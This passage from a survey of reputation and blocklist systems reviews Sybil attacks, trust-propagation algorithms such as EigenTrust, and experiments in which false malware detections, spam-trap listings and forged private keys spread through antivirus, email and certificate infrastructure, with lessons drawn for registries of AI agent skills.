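All these thresholds count ratings, and an attacker with fake (Sybil) identities can supply as many as it likes. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, considered whether a computer could tell that two remote identities belong to different parties without a central authority to vouch for them. The model's assumptions favor the defender because every message arrives and nobody can break the encryption.

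One approach is to test each identity directly with a task that uses up a machine's resources, such as a computing puzzle with a time limit. This fails in two ways:

- A machine with 50 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as 50 participants, because the test has to be easy enough for the weakest.
- Unless everyone takes the test at the same moment, even a weak machine can pass it under one name, then under a second, and so on without limit.

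The other approach is to accept newcomers that existing members vouch for. If three members' approval is enough, an attacker that gets three identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. This approach is also vulnerable when honest members test newcomers at different times. With 90 honest members, an attacker with one weak machine can show a different identity to each group of three and end up with 30 identities, each vouched for by three honest members.

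Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority, except under unrealistic conditions. Participants would need nearly identical resources, and all of them would have to test every identity simultaneously. Agents are far from meeting the first condition, since some run on laptops and others in company data centres.

The authority can be implicit, as when a system identifies machines by their internet addresses and so relies on the organisations that allocate them. Douceur warned that an unrelated change, such as privacy extensions that let machines vary their addresses, can break such a system. A registry that allows one account per email address relies in the same way on email providers, many of which give out addresses for free. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of the papers it covered either proposed certification or offered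 no solution. Certification works only if the authority can ensure that each party gets exactly one certificate.

### Scores that start from a trusted party

A service might instead accept that some identities are fake and look for a scoring rule that no one can exploit by creating them. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric rule has this property, except the useless one that gives everyone the same score. A symmetric rule treats all identities alike, so scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, and swapping two names only swaps their scores.

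In the proof, an agent M that is not at the top of the ranking creates a fake copy of every other agent. M has the copies rate each other and M exactly as the originals do, and it rates the copies as it rates the originals. The network now consists of two identical halves joined at M. A symmetric rule must give the top agent and its copy the same score because their positions in the network are identical. M controls the copy, so it now has at least a share of first place. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which the attacker may add only one fake identity.

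Some asymmetric rules avoid this result by starting from a party the user has chosen to trust, often the user itself. A small network illustrates the difference. Agent S reports eight successful jobs by A and five by B. A reports three by M, and B and M each report two by C. M then creates ten fake agents. Each reports 100 successful jobs by M, and M reports 100 by each of them.

One rule counts every successful job anyone reports. The other, called max-flow, treats each report as a pipe whose capacity is the number of jobs, and scores an agent by how much could flow to it from S.

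| Agent | Total jobs, before the fakes | Total jobs, after | Max-flow from S, before | Max-flow from S, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| M | 3 | 1,003 | 3 | 3 |
| Each fake | – | 100 | – | 3 |

Under max-flow, M's own score stays at 3, because every route from S to M or its fakes still passes through A's report of three jobs. But each of the ten fakes now has a score of 3 as well. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) argue in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that the attacker's profit should be measured as the sum of all its identities' scores. Here the sum rises from 3 to 33, and more fakes would raise it further. If S gave free work to anyone with a score of 3, M could collect it eleven times.

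M can also rise in the ranking by lowering C's score. Half of that score flows through M, so if M withdraws its report, C falls from 4 to 2 and M overtakes it. Loiseau classes max-flow as Sybil-proof for scores but not for rankings, and PathRank, which orders agents by the number of steps from S, as Sybil-proof for both. Under PathRank, the fakes can't be closer to S than M is, and M can't increase the distance to any agent whose shortest route avoids M. PathRank's ranking is cruder, though, because A and B tie at one step even though S has had more successful jobs from A.

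Another drawback is that each subscriber gets its own scores. A shared service can publish a single list only if all its subscribers start from the same trusted party, and that party then becomes a central authority.

### What pre-trusted peers contribute

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes a shared reputation score for file-sharing networks, where malicious peers (participating computers) were distributing fake files. Each peer counts its satisfactory downloads from every other peer and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones. It then sets negative results to zero and scales the rest to add up to 1. This fixed total prevents a peer from giving an ally an arbitrarily high rating.

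The final score is where a random walk spends its time. The walk moves from peer to peer, choosing the next in proportion to the current peer's trust. At each step there is also a probability a of jumping back to one of a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers. In symbols, the list of scores t satisfies

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

where C holds the peers' trust in one another (Cᵀ is C with rows and columns exchanged) and p divides the jumps among the pre-trusted peers.

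Without the jumps, a group of malicious peers that trust only each other is a trap. Any walk that wanders in never leaves, so the group eventually takes the whole score. Suppose every honest peer gives a fraction e of its trust to the group. In the long run, as many walks must enter the group as leave it, which makes the group's share of the total score

(1 − a)e / (a + (1 − a)e)

If honest peers give the group 1% of their trust and a is 10%, its share is 8.3%. With no jumps (a = 0), its share is 100%. The number of members doesn't appear in the formula, so adding Sybil identities inside the group doesn't raise its score. To gain more, the group has to win more trust from honest peers.

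Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network of 63 good peers, three of them pre-trusted, and added malicious groups of various sizes. When 40% of all peers were malicious, about 87% of downloads were fake without the scores and about 10% with them. About 5% of downloads would have been bad even with no malicious peers, because good peers shared some faulty files by mistake.

Reputation laundering, in which malicious peers earn trust by sharing some genuine files, worked better. In a network where about a quarter of peers were malicious, they did the most damage by providing genuine files half the time, and 28% of downloads were then fake. They needed fewer genuine uploads when some of them supplied only genuine files and gave all the trust they earned to others that supplied only fakes. The group then needed about 400 genuine uploads to spread 5,000 fake ones, compared with more than 1,000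 when each peer mixed the two.

EigenTrust doesn't address an attacker that sends a virus once in every hundred uploads and behaves well otherwise. Kamvar and colleagues thought this gap tolerable on networks where people mostly traded music and films. The gap is more serious for agents, since a tool that works 99 times and then steals a password could do far more harm than a fake song.

The defense also depends on the choice of pre-trusted peers. If one of them belongs to the malicious group, the jumps send trust into the group instead of moving it out. Because the algorithm sets negative totals to zero, a peer with a terrible record looks the same as one that nobody has tried. This limits slander, since an enemy can do no more than withhold trust, but it also means the scores can't serve as a blocklist.

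### The cost of being new

EigenTrust sends 10% of downloads to peers with a score of zero, to give unproven peers a chance. An attacker can flood this pool with new identities, each of which delivers one fake file and disappears. Honest newcomers are then so outnumbered that few peers download from them. Kamvar and colleagues suggested making each new peer solve a puzzle that computers cannot, such as reading text in an image. This would not work for an agent registry, because its honest users are also programs.

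Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modeled what a community loses when its members can freely take new names. In their model, a large population pairs off at random in every period. Two players who cooperate get 1 each, and two who defect get 0 each. If only one defects, that player gets 2 and the other loses 1. After each period, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Everyone can see the history attached to a name, but a player who takes a new name looks exactly like a newcomer.

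If names are permanent, players can cooperate almost all the time by punishing only those who misbehaved in the previous period. If players can change names freely, one can cheat, gain the extra payoff of 1 and return under a new name. The whole population could deter this by refusing to cooperate ever again after a single defection, but then one malicious player or one mistake would end all cooperation.

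A sturdier arrangement makes newcomers pay dues. Veterans cooperate with each other but often defect against newcomers, who must cooperate anyway. Anyone who cheats and changes names has to pay the dues again, which cancels the gain. The average payoff per period is then

1 − α / (2 − α)

where 1 would be full cooperation. If 10% of players leave each period, the community loses about 5% of the possible benefit, and if 20% leave, it loses 11%.

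Veterans must be enough better off than newcomers that nobody gains by cheating and starting over under a new identity. The least wasteful way to create that gap is to transfer value from newcomers to veterans. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does noticeably better than this in a large population where players make occasional mistakes. Giving untested agents only low-stakes work until they have a record wastes more, because nobody receives what they lose.

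An entry fee can replace the dues, but it is hard to set. In one of their examples, players stay for ten periods on average, and rich players value money a hundredth as much as poor ones. Cheating once brings an extra 1, so a fee that deters the rich must exceed 100. A poor player can expect only 10 from the whole stay and will not join. Likewise, a registration fee for agents that is too small to deter a well-funded attacker could still keep out a hobbyist's useful tool.

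A blocklist alone does not penalize newcomers. It records only bad names, so a malicious tool that returns under a new name is acceptable again until someone reports it. Subscribers can remove this advantage by requiring a good record before they use a tool, but this also penalizes honest new tools. It penalizes established tools that false reports have ruined too, because a tool that takes a new name loses the good reports it had earned.

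Newly created agents are in a worse position than the newcomers in the model. An owner may start an agent for one task and delete it an hour later, so it never becomes a veteran. Rapid turnover corresponds to a high α, and the loss grows with α. Defences that trace trust through a network don't help much. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes two such systems, SybilGuard and SybilRank, which assume that honest members are well connected and have few links to fake ones. It cites work by Schoenebeck and colleagues showing that attacks at the edge of the network defeat methods of this type, and new agents start at the edge.

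Records could instead belong to the agent's owner, whose name outlasts any one agent. Friedman and Resnick proposed a certificate that would allow this. An intermediary checks a person's true identity and issues them at most one certificate per community, cryptographically signing their pseudonym without seeing it. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The person stays anonymous but can't get a second certificate, so the community doesn't need to impose dues on newcomers who hold one. Even if an owner ran a thousand agents under one certificate, a service could count their matching complaints as one report.

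## Experiments that planted false reports in working systems

Several companies and researchers have planted false reports about a file, mail server or website key in working systems and tracked where the reports went. Because they knew the reports were false, they could be certain that anyone who later repeated or acted on one was wrong. They could also record when each new error appeared. Ordinary measurements of blocklists seldom provide this certainty or timing.

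### A clean file that more than 20 scanners flagged

Antivirus companies learn of many suspicious files through VirusTotal, the multi-engine scanner that ClawHub also uses. Anyone can upload a file to it. *Man, Myth, Malware and Multi-Scanning* (Harley and Canto, 2011) reports that VirusTotal opened in 2004 with 11 engines, and that by July 2011 it had 43 and was sending antivirus companies tens of thousands of possibly infected files a day. If one company's engine flags a file and another's passes it, the second company may receive the file as a possible miss, and is supposed to examine it before adding its own detection.

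In 2009 a German computer magazine tested whether companies did this. It created a harmless file, asked the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab to flag it as malicious, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later more than 20 scanners flagged the file, according to *On the way to better testing*, a post on Kaspersky Lab's research blog, Securelist.

Kaspersky Lab then ran a larger version and presented it to journalists in Moscow in January 2010. It created 20 harmless files, added fake detections for ten of them, and repeatedly uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. After ten days, other companies were flagging all ten files that had fake detections, and as many as 14 companies were flagging some of them.

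The other ten files took the same route without a fake detection, so they could have served as a control group, but Kaspersky Lab did not report whether scanners flagged them. If scanners had left them alone, copying would be the obvious explanation for the flags on the first ten, whereas if scanners had flagged them just as often, the files themselves probably looked suspicious. Without that comparison, the test does not show how many of the flags were copied. Kaspersky Lab conceded that some detections probably came from aggressive heuristics, which are rules that flag a file for features common in malware, but maintained that other vendors' verdicts had obviously influenced some of the results.

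ESET, a competitor that had not flagged any of the files, raised further objections in WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky, Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010). It said that several vendors had flagged only one or two of the ten files, and that at least one had called them "suspicious", and only in its online scanner. A company might also flag a file automatically and withdraw the flag after an analyst looked at it, so a VirusTotal result shows only how vendors classified the file at that time.

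ESET also pointed to a report that at least two scanners had since flagged a trivial program built with the same compiler and settings as the test files. ESET wondered whether the fake detections of the ten test files had led some scanners to treat that compiler's output as suspicious, which would affect unrelated software.

### The wrong name as a tracer

The spread of one false detection was easier to trace, although nobody had planned it as an experiment. In March 2010 Panda Security, another antivirus company, published a harmless file that customers could use to check their connection to its servers. Panda set its own scanner to flag the file. Symantec's scanner also flagged it, but only because the file was uncommon. On 20 March, Kaspersky Lab's scanner misidentified it as Bredolab, an unrelated family of malware. Panda published the dates on which other engines on VirusTotal later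 flagged it.

| Date in 2010 | Engines that had flagged the file | Engines that had called it Bredolab |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | 2 | 0 |
| 20 March | 3 | 1 |
| 31 March | 9 | 6 |
| 30 April | 17 | 11 |
| 15 May | 25 | 15 |

A heuristic can flag a harmless file by accident, but 14 more engines are unlikely to assign it to the same wrong family by chance. Two of them also repeated "djl", Kaspersky Lab's suffix for that variant. Long-run correlations between engines can't separate copying from shared evidence in this way, because a careful engine and a copying one may both name real malware correctly. However, the 25 engines represent fewer than 25 separate judgments, because three were McAfee products, two were Trend Micro's, and antivirus companies also licensed engines from one another.

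The dates also hint that it mattered which vendor flagged the file. Ten days after Panda flagged it, Symantec's was the only other engine that had done so, while six more engines flagged it within 11 days of Kaspersky Lab's detection. But this was only one file, and Panda's generic label gave other vendors less to copy.

The correction spread more slowly than the false detection. Kaspersky Lab had withdrawn its detection by 3 June, but 18 vendors were still flagging the file when a reader later rescanned it. Some of those vendors' customers may never have noticed, because antivirus products on people's computers also check allowlists and digital signatures, which can override a flag shown on VirusTotal.

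Boris Sharov, chief executive of the Russian antivirus company Dr.Web, described another test to KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site. Dr.Web had sent two harmless, slightly modified files to a testing laboratory and told it they were clean. Seven antivirus products flagged them almost immediately, and a week later half of all the products did. Dr.Web never flagged the files itself, so the first seven false positives were genuine mistakes. The later ones may have been copied, or the other engines may have reacted to the same modifications. The only evidence for the test is Sharov's recollection more than three years later.

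Uploading a file for a second opinion can set off the same process. *The Power of Virustotal to Turn Harmless Binaries Malicious* (Ullrich, 2014) relays a report from an investigator whose scanner had flagged a desktop management program. The investigator uploaded the program to VirusTotal, where 14 of about 50 other engines also flagged it. More vendors flagged it afterwards, including the one that protected the investigator's own organisation, whose software then began to quarantine the program. This single anecdote doesn't establish whether the upload caused the later flags.

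### Why copying paid

Kaspersky Lab blamed the comparative tests that magazines commissioned. A cheap test might use hundreds of thousands of files, far more than a tester could examine. Testers checked a subset and classified the rest by who had supplied them and how many scanners flagged them. ESET knew of one test that counted a file as malicious if at least four scanners flagged it.

An invented example shows how such tests punished accuracy. Suppose a test contains 950 malicious files and 50 harmless ones that many scanners flag by mistake, and the tester counts all 1,000 as malicious. A scanner that catches 98% of the real malware and passes the harmless files scores 93.1%. A scanner that catches the same share of malware but copies the 50 mistakes scores 98.1%. Scores of 99% were common, so a five-point difference would have put a company at a serious disadvantage.

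Harley and Canto described an even more circular procedure, in which a tester submitted files it presumed to be malicious to VirusTotal to compare the scanners, then used the same results to decide which files were malicious. Canto worked for the company that ran VirusTotal, which had long warned against using the service to rank products.

Vendors disagreed about the remedy. Kaspersky Lab wanted tests that ran fewer, checked files on real machines. ESET replied that the problem was the failure to check files, which could happen in a test of any design. The two companies then published a joint statement, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*. It supported running fewer, properly checked files and acknowledged that false positives spreading between vendors could seriously bias comparative tests.

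Kurt Wismer defended copying in a comment on the KrebsOnSecurity article. He argued that a competitor's verdict was among the most reliable information a vendor received, and that companies that truly worked together would divide the files among themselves. Another reader said that more than 100,000 new samples appeared each day, too many for any one company to analyse. Copying is reasonable as long as somebody does the analysis, but in the planted cases companies copied verdicts on files that nobody had examined and found harmful.

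Developers of scanners for agent skills could face the same incentive. Nearly all of ClawHub's ratings came from one model, so a developer who tuned a new scanner to match them would get better results by reproducing that model's mistakes.

### When someone did it to cause harm

On 6 March 2013, someone fed Microsoft's automated antivirus systems hundreds of harmless files altered to resemble known malware. The systems generated detection rules for the altered files, and some of those rules also matched the legitimate originals. The next day, Microsoft's antivirus software began to treat a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a file utility as malware. According to *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013), the mistake affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft took up to eight hours to correct it.

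The attacker needed no reputation for this, because the files acquired one as companies passed them on. *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) reports about 300 altered files in March and April 2013, and about 2,000 junk files from the end of April onwards. Microsoft never saw either kind in ordinary circulation, yet many vendors flagged them and shared them further. Two of the files reached the August test set of AV-Test, an independent laboratory. Vendors had given the files to services that pool samples, which passed them to testers, who trusted them because they came from vendors. A company that ignored the worthless files then risked a lower test score.

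Other companies had similar trouble. AVG's former technology chief told Reuters that the company received waves of bad samples about four times a year for roughly four years, until early 2013. Avast found many different doctored network drivers in several language versions. Kaspersky Lab said that in November 2012 an unknown party tricked it into flagging files from the games platform Steam and the internet companies Tencent and Mail.ru.

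In August 2015 Reuters published allegations by two anonymous former employees that Kaspersky Lab itself had run such a campaign. They said the company had secretly caused false positives at Microsoft, AVG, Avast and other rivals for more than ten years, most actively between 2009 and 2013. They said its co-founder Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to retaliate against smaller companies that he believed were copying his software. They also said the company stepped up the sabotage when its complaints about copying, including the 2010 test, changed little.

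Eugene Kaspersky (2015), in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, called the accusations "complete nonsense" and said the events of 2012 and 2013 were a coordinated attack that had also hurt his company. Kaspersky Lab (2015) said it had never run such a secret campaign. It described the 2010 test as a single experiment with 20 useless files, which it had made public and handed to journalists.

The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. The former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail, Reuters had no evidence connecting Kaspersky Lab to the printer incident, and the denial comes from the accused party. The 2010 test shows that Kaspersky Lab understood how false flags spread, but everyone who had read about the test understood this too. Sharov, a direct competitor, was not convinced that Kaspersky Lab would have attacked other companies deliberately, and Avast's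 chief operating officer suspected well-equipped malware writers. Leading vendors met privately in October 2013 to compare what they knew. *Antivirus industry damaged by the Kaspersky’case* (Paganini, 2015) quotes a statement that mentions "interesting theories" but no breakthrough. Batchelder told his staff at Microsoft not to look for the culprit, because whoever it was had exploited a weakness that the whole industry shared.

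### Harmless mail servers on 14 blocklists

Much stronger evidence comes from a 2025 study of spam blocklists. In *HADES Attack*, Li, Lu and colleagues set up their own harmless mail servers and got them listed by 14 of the 29 blocklist providers they studied.

They first measured how many organisations such a listing could affect. Coremail, a large Chinese email company, supplied 190 million rejection notices from 15 months, many of which named the blocklist responsible. The notices identified 307,244 receiving domains that used a blocklist, and more than 90% of those domains used Spamhaus. Of the 100 domains that received the most mail from Coremail, 53 used a blocklist, and all 53 used Spamhaus.

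About 95% of the domains appeared to rely on a single provider. The true share may be somewhat lower, because a server that stops at the first match names only one list in each notice. The total number of domains is a minimum, because some notices refer only to "many" lists without naming them. Still, few of these servers seem to require a match on a second list before they reject a message. To test the effect of one listing, Li and colleagues sent mail to 15 popular email services from one of their own servers that Spamhaus had listed. Seven rejected more than 99% of it.

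Many blocklist providers treat mail that reaches a spam trap as near-proof of spamming. But the message's arrival doesn't show why the server sent it, and an outsider may be able to cause the server to send it. Three providers also listed domain names without checking that the mail had really come from them. An attacker therefore doesn't have to persuade anybody that the victim is a spammer, because the provider's own detector produces the evidence.

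Spamhaus listed a test server within three minutes, after very few messages, while the slowest providers took 24 hours. Entries expired automatically after three to 30 days, depending on the provider, except at one provider that removed its entry only on request. The Spamhaus entry lasted seven days. Li and colleagues ran each test three times with new addresses and averaged the results.

Li and colleagues name two providers, Uceprotect and Spfbl, that listed a server because of mail sent to their data-sharing partners. The study's timing results include a third, Brukalai. Spfbl listed a server this way within five minutes, and the test servers got onto its list only through partner data. A provider that exposes no traps of its own can still import a false positive from a partner.

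Appeals can also depend on other lists. Justspam, one of the 29 providers, considers early removal only if the sender is absent from 14 other popular blocklists. Justspam did not list the test servers, but a sender it did list would first have to get any mistaken listings on those 14 blocklists removed. Three providers charge for early removal, up to $500 in some cases.

For ethical reasons, Li and colleagues tried to get only their own servers listed. They used eight cloud servers that no other customer shared, with the hosting company's permission, and sent email to invented recipients. Established servers might be harder to list than these new ones because they have a record of good behaviour. To address this, they monitored 50,987 mail servers belonging to popular domains and found that 77% appeared on at least one blocklist within two months. Most evidently had no permanent exemption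 from listing, although some of the listings may have been deserved.

Accidents can produce the same effect. People who mistype an address sometimes write to a spam trap, and Coremail's customers did so many thousands of times in the 15 months. On 6 February 2023 they sent 1,690 messages to Spamhaus traps. That day other servers rejected 476,108 of Coremail's messages because of Spamhaus listings, compared with a daily average of 18,847 rejected messages. Li and colleagues attribute the surge to the misdirected mail.

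Some blocklist subscribers are domain registries, which manage endings such as .xyz and .online and can suspend a name so that its website and email stop working. Li and colleagues followed newly registered domains for a month and concluded that four registries, which together manage 51 endings, suspend names because they appear on blocklists. Under four endings, every listed name in the sample was suspended, and one registry typically acted within about a day. The study didn't test whether a planted listing would lead a registry to suspend an innocent domain, but a registry that relies on the list alone couldn't tell a planted listing from a genuine one.

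Li and colleagues reported the weakness to all 14 providers, and five had acknowledged it by publication. Spfbl promised a fix. SpamCop and Mailspike confirmed the problem but said that defences would be expensive, while Gbudb and Surbl recognised the potential harm but did not consider themselves significantly affected. Li and colleagues suspect that some providers feel little pressure to act because they see themselves as supplying information, while somebody else decides whether to reject mail. Lewis and Sergeant's guidelines divide responsibility in much the same way.

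### Revoking a certificate on forged evidence

Blocklist operators have to infer intent from behaviour, so some mistakes are unavoidable. The journalist Hanno Böck ran a test using a claim that the recipient could have checked conclusively. Each website certificate has a matching private key, which the site's owner must keep secret because anyone who has it can impersonate the site. If a key leaks, the issuing authority must revoke the certificate within 24 hours.

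In *How I tricked Symantec with a Fake Private Key*, Böck (2017) describes registering two domains under a hidden identity and obtaining a test certificate for each, one from Symantec and one from Comodo, then the largest certificate authorities. He published a forged private key for each certificate and reported both keys as leaked. Comodo replied that something was wrong with the key, while Symantec revoked the certificate.

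Each certificate contains a public key, and a private key file usually includes a copy of it. A superficial check confirms only that these public parts match, and Böck's forged key passed that check even though it would not have worked. A complete check also tests whether the private part is valid, for example by using it to sign a message and verifying the signature with the certificate. This takes a computer almost no time and requires no judgment.

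Böck found the same mistake in most of the instructions he found online, including pages published by IBM, Symantec and Comodo. Comodo's staff had evidently not followed their company's page. A function in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, also compared only the public parts, a limitation noted in its documentation. Certificate authorities could therefore have made the same error without copying each other's decisions, by learning the same faulty method. The operator of one of the websites commented under Böck's post that its checking tool now performed the full test.

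Böck hid his false claims among ten real leaked keys he had found, which could have lent the false claims some credibility. He didn't submit a forged key on its own, so we can't tell whether the genuine reports made Symantec less careful.

The mistake was also hard for its victim to understand. Böck told Symantec under his real name that the key was faulty. When he then asked, as the domain's owner, why the certificate was gone, Symantec's support staff still said the private key had been compromised. They never mentioned the published file, so a real owner could not have examined the evidence or disproved it. In a reply quoted by Lifehacker Australia, Symantec later acknowledged a gap in how it matched keys and said it had corrected the procedure. It also promised to review how it informed certificate owners. Böck tested one certificate at each of two authorities, which proves that the error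 was possible but is too few to estimate how common it was.

### Trust in the source, and how far it carries over to agents

Antivirus vendors accepted a respected competitor's label, blocklist operators accepted whatever reached their traps or their partners, and Symantec accepted a file in the right format from someone whose other reports were true. All of them had automated or shortened their checks because such evidence had usually been good. The work needed for a thorough check differed. Symantec could have tested the key in moments, but an antivirus company might have needed an analyst to examine the labeled file, and a blocklist operator may have no way to learn why a server sent a message. Reports about agent skills probably resemble the antivirus case, since somebody has to read the instructions and decide what an agent would do with them.

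None of the tests planted the same claim under both a respected name and an unknown one, so we can't tell from them how much the source's reputation contributed. Panda's file accidentally came closest to doing this. The antivirus tests are also small and old, and the companies that ran them were exposing their competitors' errors. By 2015, security executives were telling Reuters that vendors had become less willing to accept a rival's verdict. Li and colleagues' study has fewer of these problems, but mail servers follow fixed rules and so are simpler than agents.

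ClawHub relies partly on VirusTotal, so an agent skill could be falsely flagged in the same way as the magazine's file. Koc and colleagues found low agreement among ClawHub's three scanners, which suggests that the scanners don't copy one another, but copying among the engines inside VirusTotal would be harder to detect.

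## Measurements of spam blocklists and threat feeds

Experiments with planted reports prove that a false entry can spread, but they don't measure how many false entries ordinary lists contain. Other researchers have tried to estimate this number by observing lists in normal use. Because they did not create the errors, they need another way to decide which entries are wrong, and the error rates they report depend heavily on the method they choose.

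### One address, many users

Websites hosted by Cloudflare, a company that protects sites from attacks, kept blocking a home internet user or asking them to solve a puzzle. The user shared a public internet address with many other people. One of those people had been running a spam campaign, and many blocklists had listed the address. The listings were accurate, because the address did send spam, but they also penalised everyone else who used it.

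In *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020) monitored 151 public blocklists for 83 days in 2019 and 2020. They looked for addresses that several people share at once or that providers keep reassigning to new customers.

They found shared addresses through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network whose participants tell one another how to reach their neighbours:

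1. A crawler asks participants for their neighbours and notes any address that appears with more than one port number. (Programs that share an address use different ports.)
2. One person may simply have changed ports, so the crawler sends a message to every port it has seen at that address.
3. If at least two ports reply, with different identifiers, the crawler counts the address as shared.

Ramanathan and colleagues identified reassigned addresses using RIPE Atlas, a network of small measuring devices that volunteers keep at home. Each device's log records the address it connected from. They examined 16 months of logs from 15,703 devices and kept the 629 that had used at least eight addresses, all from the same network, and had changed address about once a day or more. They also treated the block of 256 addresses around each of those addresses as reassigned, because providers usually manage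 neighbouring addresses together. An older method, which sends test messages to addresses and records which reply, found about as many reassigned addresses on the lists.

About 60% of the blocklists contained at least one shared address, and 53% contained at least one reassigned address. The shared and reassigned addresses found made up at most 2.4% of the 2.2 million addresses on the lists. The true share could be higher, since the crawler could see only BitTorrent users and most of the devices were in Europe and North America.

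The crawler found only two active users at 68.5% of the shared addresses, but it found 78 at one of them. The true numbers are probably much higher, because most people don't use BitTorrent. Entries for shared addresses lasted ten days on average, and some lasted the full 44 days of the longer observation period. Entries for reassigned addresses lasted only three days on average, but those addresses moved to a new user about once a day, so a typical entry probably blocked someone other than the original user for most of the time it was listed.

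Ramanathan and colleagues did not check whether the other users of a listed address were innocent, and some may have had infected computers. The figures therefore count the people a listing could wrongly affect rather than those it did.

They also surveyed 65 network operators recruited through professional mailing lists. Of these, 85% used outside blocklists, with an average of two paid lists and ten public ones, and 59% used lists to block traffic directly. Fewer than 35% fed the entries into a system that weighs them with other evidence. Of the 34 operators who answered the questions about address reuse, 26 said that reassigned addresses made blocklists less accurate, and 19 said the same of shared addresses. Some manually overrode entries for address ranges they believed providers reassign. One operator checked its own addresses against blocklists before giving them to new customers.

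A threat feed for agents can cause the same kind of damage if it lists the address of a server that hosts tools from many developers. An entry that names one tool and version would avoid this.

### Error rates of spam blocklists

Sinha, Bailey and Jahanian (2008), in *Shades of Grey*, tested four spam blocklists on just over a million messages that reached a university network in about ten days of June 2008. They identified spam with SpamAssassin, which adds points for each suspicious feature of a message and classifies it as spam if it scores above 5. They first checked the program on four email accounts sorted by hand. It wrongly flagged at most 0.6% of the legitimate messages and missed between 4% and 6% of the spam.

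| Blocklist | Share of legitimate messages that came from listed addresses | Share of legitimate senders on the list | Share of spam that the list missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NJABL | 0.2% | 0.5% | 98.4% |
| SORBS | 9.5% | 26.9% | 64.8% |
| SpamCop | 2.3% | 13.6% | 34.9% |
| Spamhaus | 0.6% | 5.2% | 36.3% |

The error rates are higher for senders than for messages because ten large sources sent about 80% of the legitimate mail, and the lists mostly omitted such sources. A per-message error rate therefore misses much of the harm to small senders. SORBS, however, listed six of Google's mail servers.

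The three larger lists agreed far more often about spam than about legitimate mail, so requiring a match on two lists would have worked well. According to Sinha and colleagues' figures, at least one of the three listed the senders of 79% of the spam and 11.4% of the legitimate messages. At least two listed the senders of 64% of the spam but only 1% of the legitimate messages. The lists' errors were not fully independent, however, since SORBS and SpamCop both listed the senders of 0.8% of legitimate messages, almost four times the rate that independent errors would produce.

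All these figures depend on how SpamAssassin classified the messages. When Sinha and colleagues raised its spam threshold from 5 to 5.5, Spamhaus' false positive rate rose from 0.6% to 4.0%, although the blocklist had not changed. The rate rose because some messages from listed senders had scored just over 5 and now counted as legitimate.

SpamAssassin's own mistakes could matter even more. It classed about 80% of the messages as spam. If it missed 5% of the spam on this network too, about a fifth of the messages it passed as legitimate were really spam, which is enough to account for all the lists' apparent false positives. But its standard rules add points when a sender is on certain blocklists. This pushes some legitimate messages from listed senders over the spam threshold, so they no longer count as false positives. The two problems bias the lists' measured false positive rate in opposite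 directions, and the study doesn't measure either.

NJABL and SORBS have since closed, so the table is now mainly of historical interest. The 2025 study by Li, Lu and colleagues can't replace it, because they counted how many popular domains' mail servers appeared on blocklists but did not establish how many were listed correctly.

In *Detecting Gray in Black and White* (2010), Rossow, Czerwinski and colleagues looked for contradictions between lists instead of judging messages. For 20 days in August 2009, they compared four blocklists with an anti-spam company's allowlist of about 12,000 addresses. On an average day, 6.3% of the allowlisted addresses were also on a blocklist. Most of these were on Spamhaus' Policy Block List, where a listing does not mean that an address has sent spam. The addresses on both an allowlist and a blocklist sent little mail, accounting for about one in 6,300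 lookups at a server that answered blocklist queries.

Rossow and colleagues tried to determine automatically which list is wrong when lists contradict each other. Their program gave an address points if its name looked like a mail server's, such as one containing "smtp". It subtracted points if the name looked like a home connection's or if well-regarded blocklists had listed the address. They compared the scores with the anti-spam company's records of how much of each address's mail was legitimate. The program misclassified 45% of the 1,538 addresses that had both a clear score and a clear record. Nearly all of the errors were mail servers that it classified as spammers although more than 90% of their mail was legitimate.

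Rossow and colleagues concluded that no automatic method could sort such addresses into good and bad, because many belonged on both lists. A legitimate mail server sends spam when someone steals a customer's password, or when a customer forwards all incoming mail, including spam, to another account. An agent that works normally until a malicious web page hijacks it would be just as hard to classify.

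### Feeds that barely overlap

Threat feeds cover more kinds of attack than spam blocklists, and their entries are harder to check. For *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), Li, Dunn and colleagues collected 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight feeds of malicious files from December 2017 to July 2018. They knew of no way to verify every entry, so they compiled addresses that a feed should not contain. These belonged to very popular websites, to content delivery networks (which serve many unrelated sites from the same machines), or to no reachable network.

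Of the 47 feeds, 33 contained at least one unreachable address, and 21 contained addresses of popular sites, including GitHub and Dropbox. In one commercial malware feed, about 1.7% of the new entries were addresses of popular sites or content delivery networks. Some unreachable addresses may be listed deliberately, because certain spam lists include address ranges that criminals control but aren't currently using. Apart from these, the test gives a minimum for the errors in a feed, because it cannot detect errors such as a wrongly listed small business website.

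The feeds overlapped very little. Of the addresses listed for scanning the internet for weaknesses, 73% appeared in only one feed. The share was 88% for password-guessing attacks and over 97% for the other four categories.

Small overlap between feeds suggests poor coverage, by the same reasoning biologists use to estimate fish populations. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If only 3% of the marked fish do, the second catch probably contains about 3% of the fish in the lake. Likewise, if only 3% of one feed's entries appear in another, the second feed probably covers about 3% of the threats that the first could have found. This assumes that the two feeds find threats independently. Two feeds that monitor different parts of the internet could each cover their own part thoroughly and still have no entries in common.

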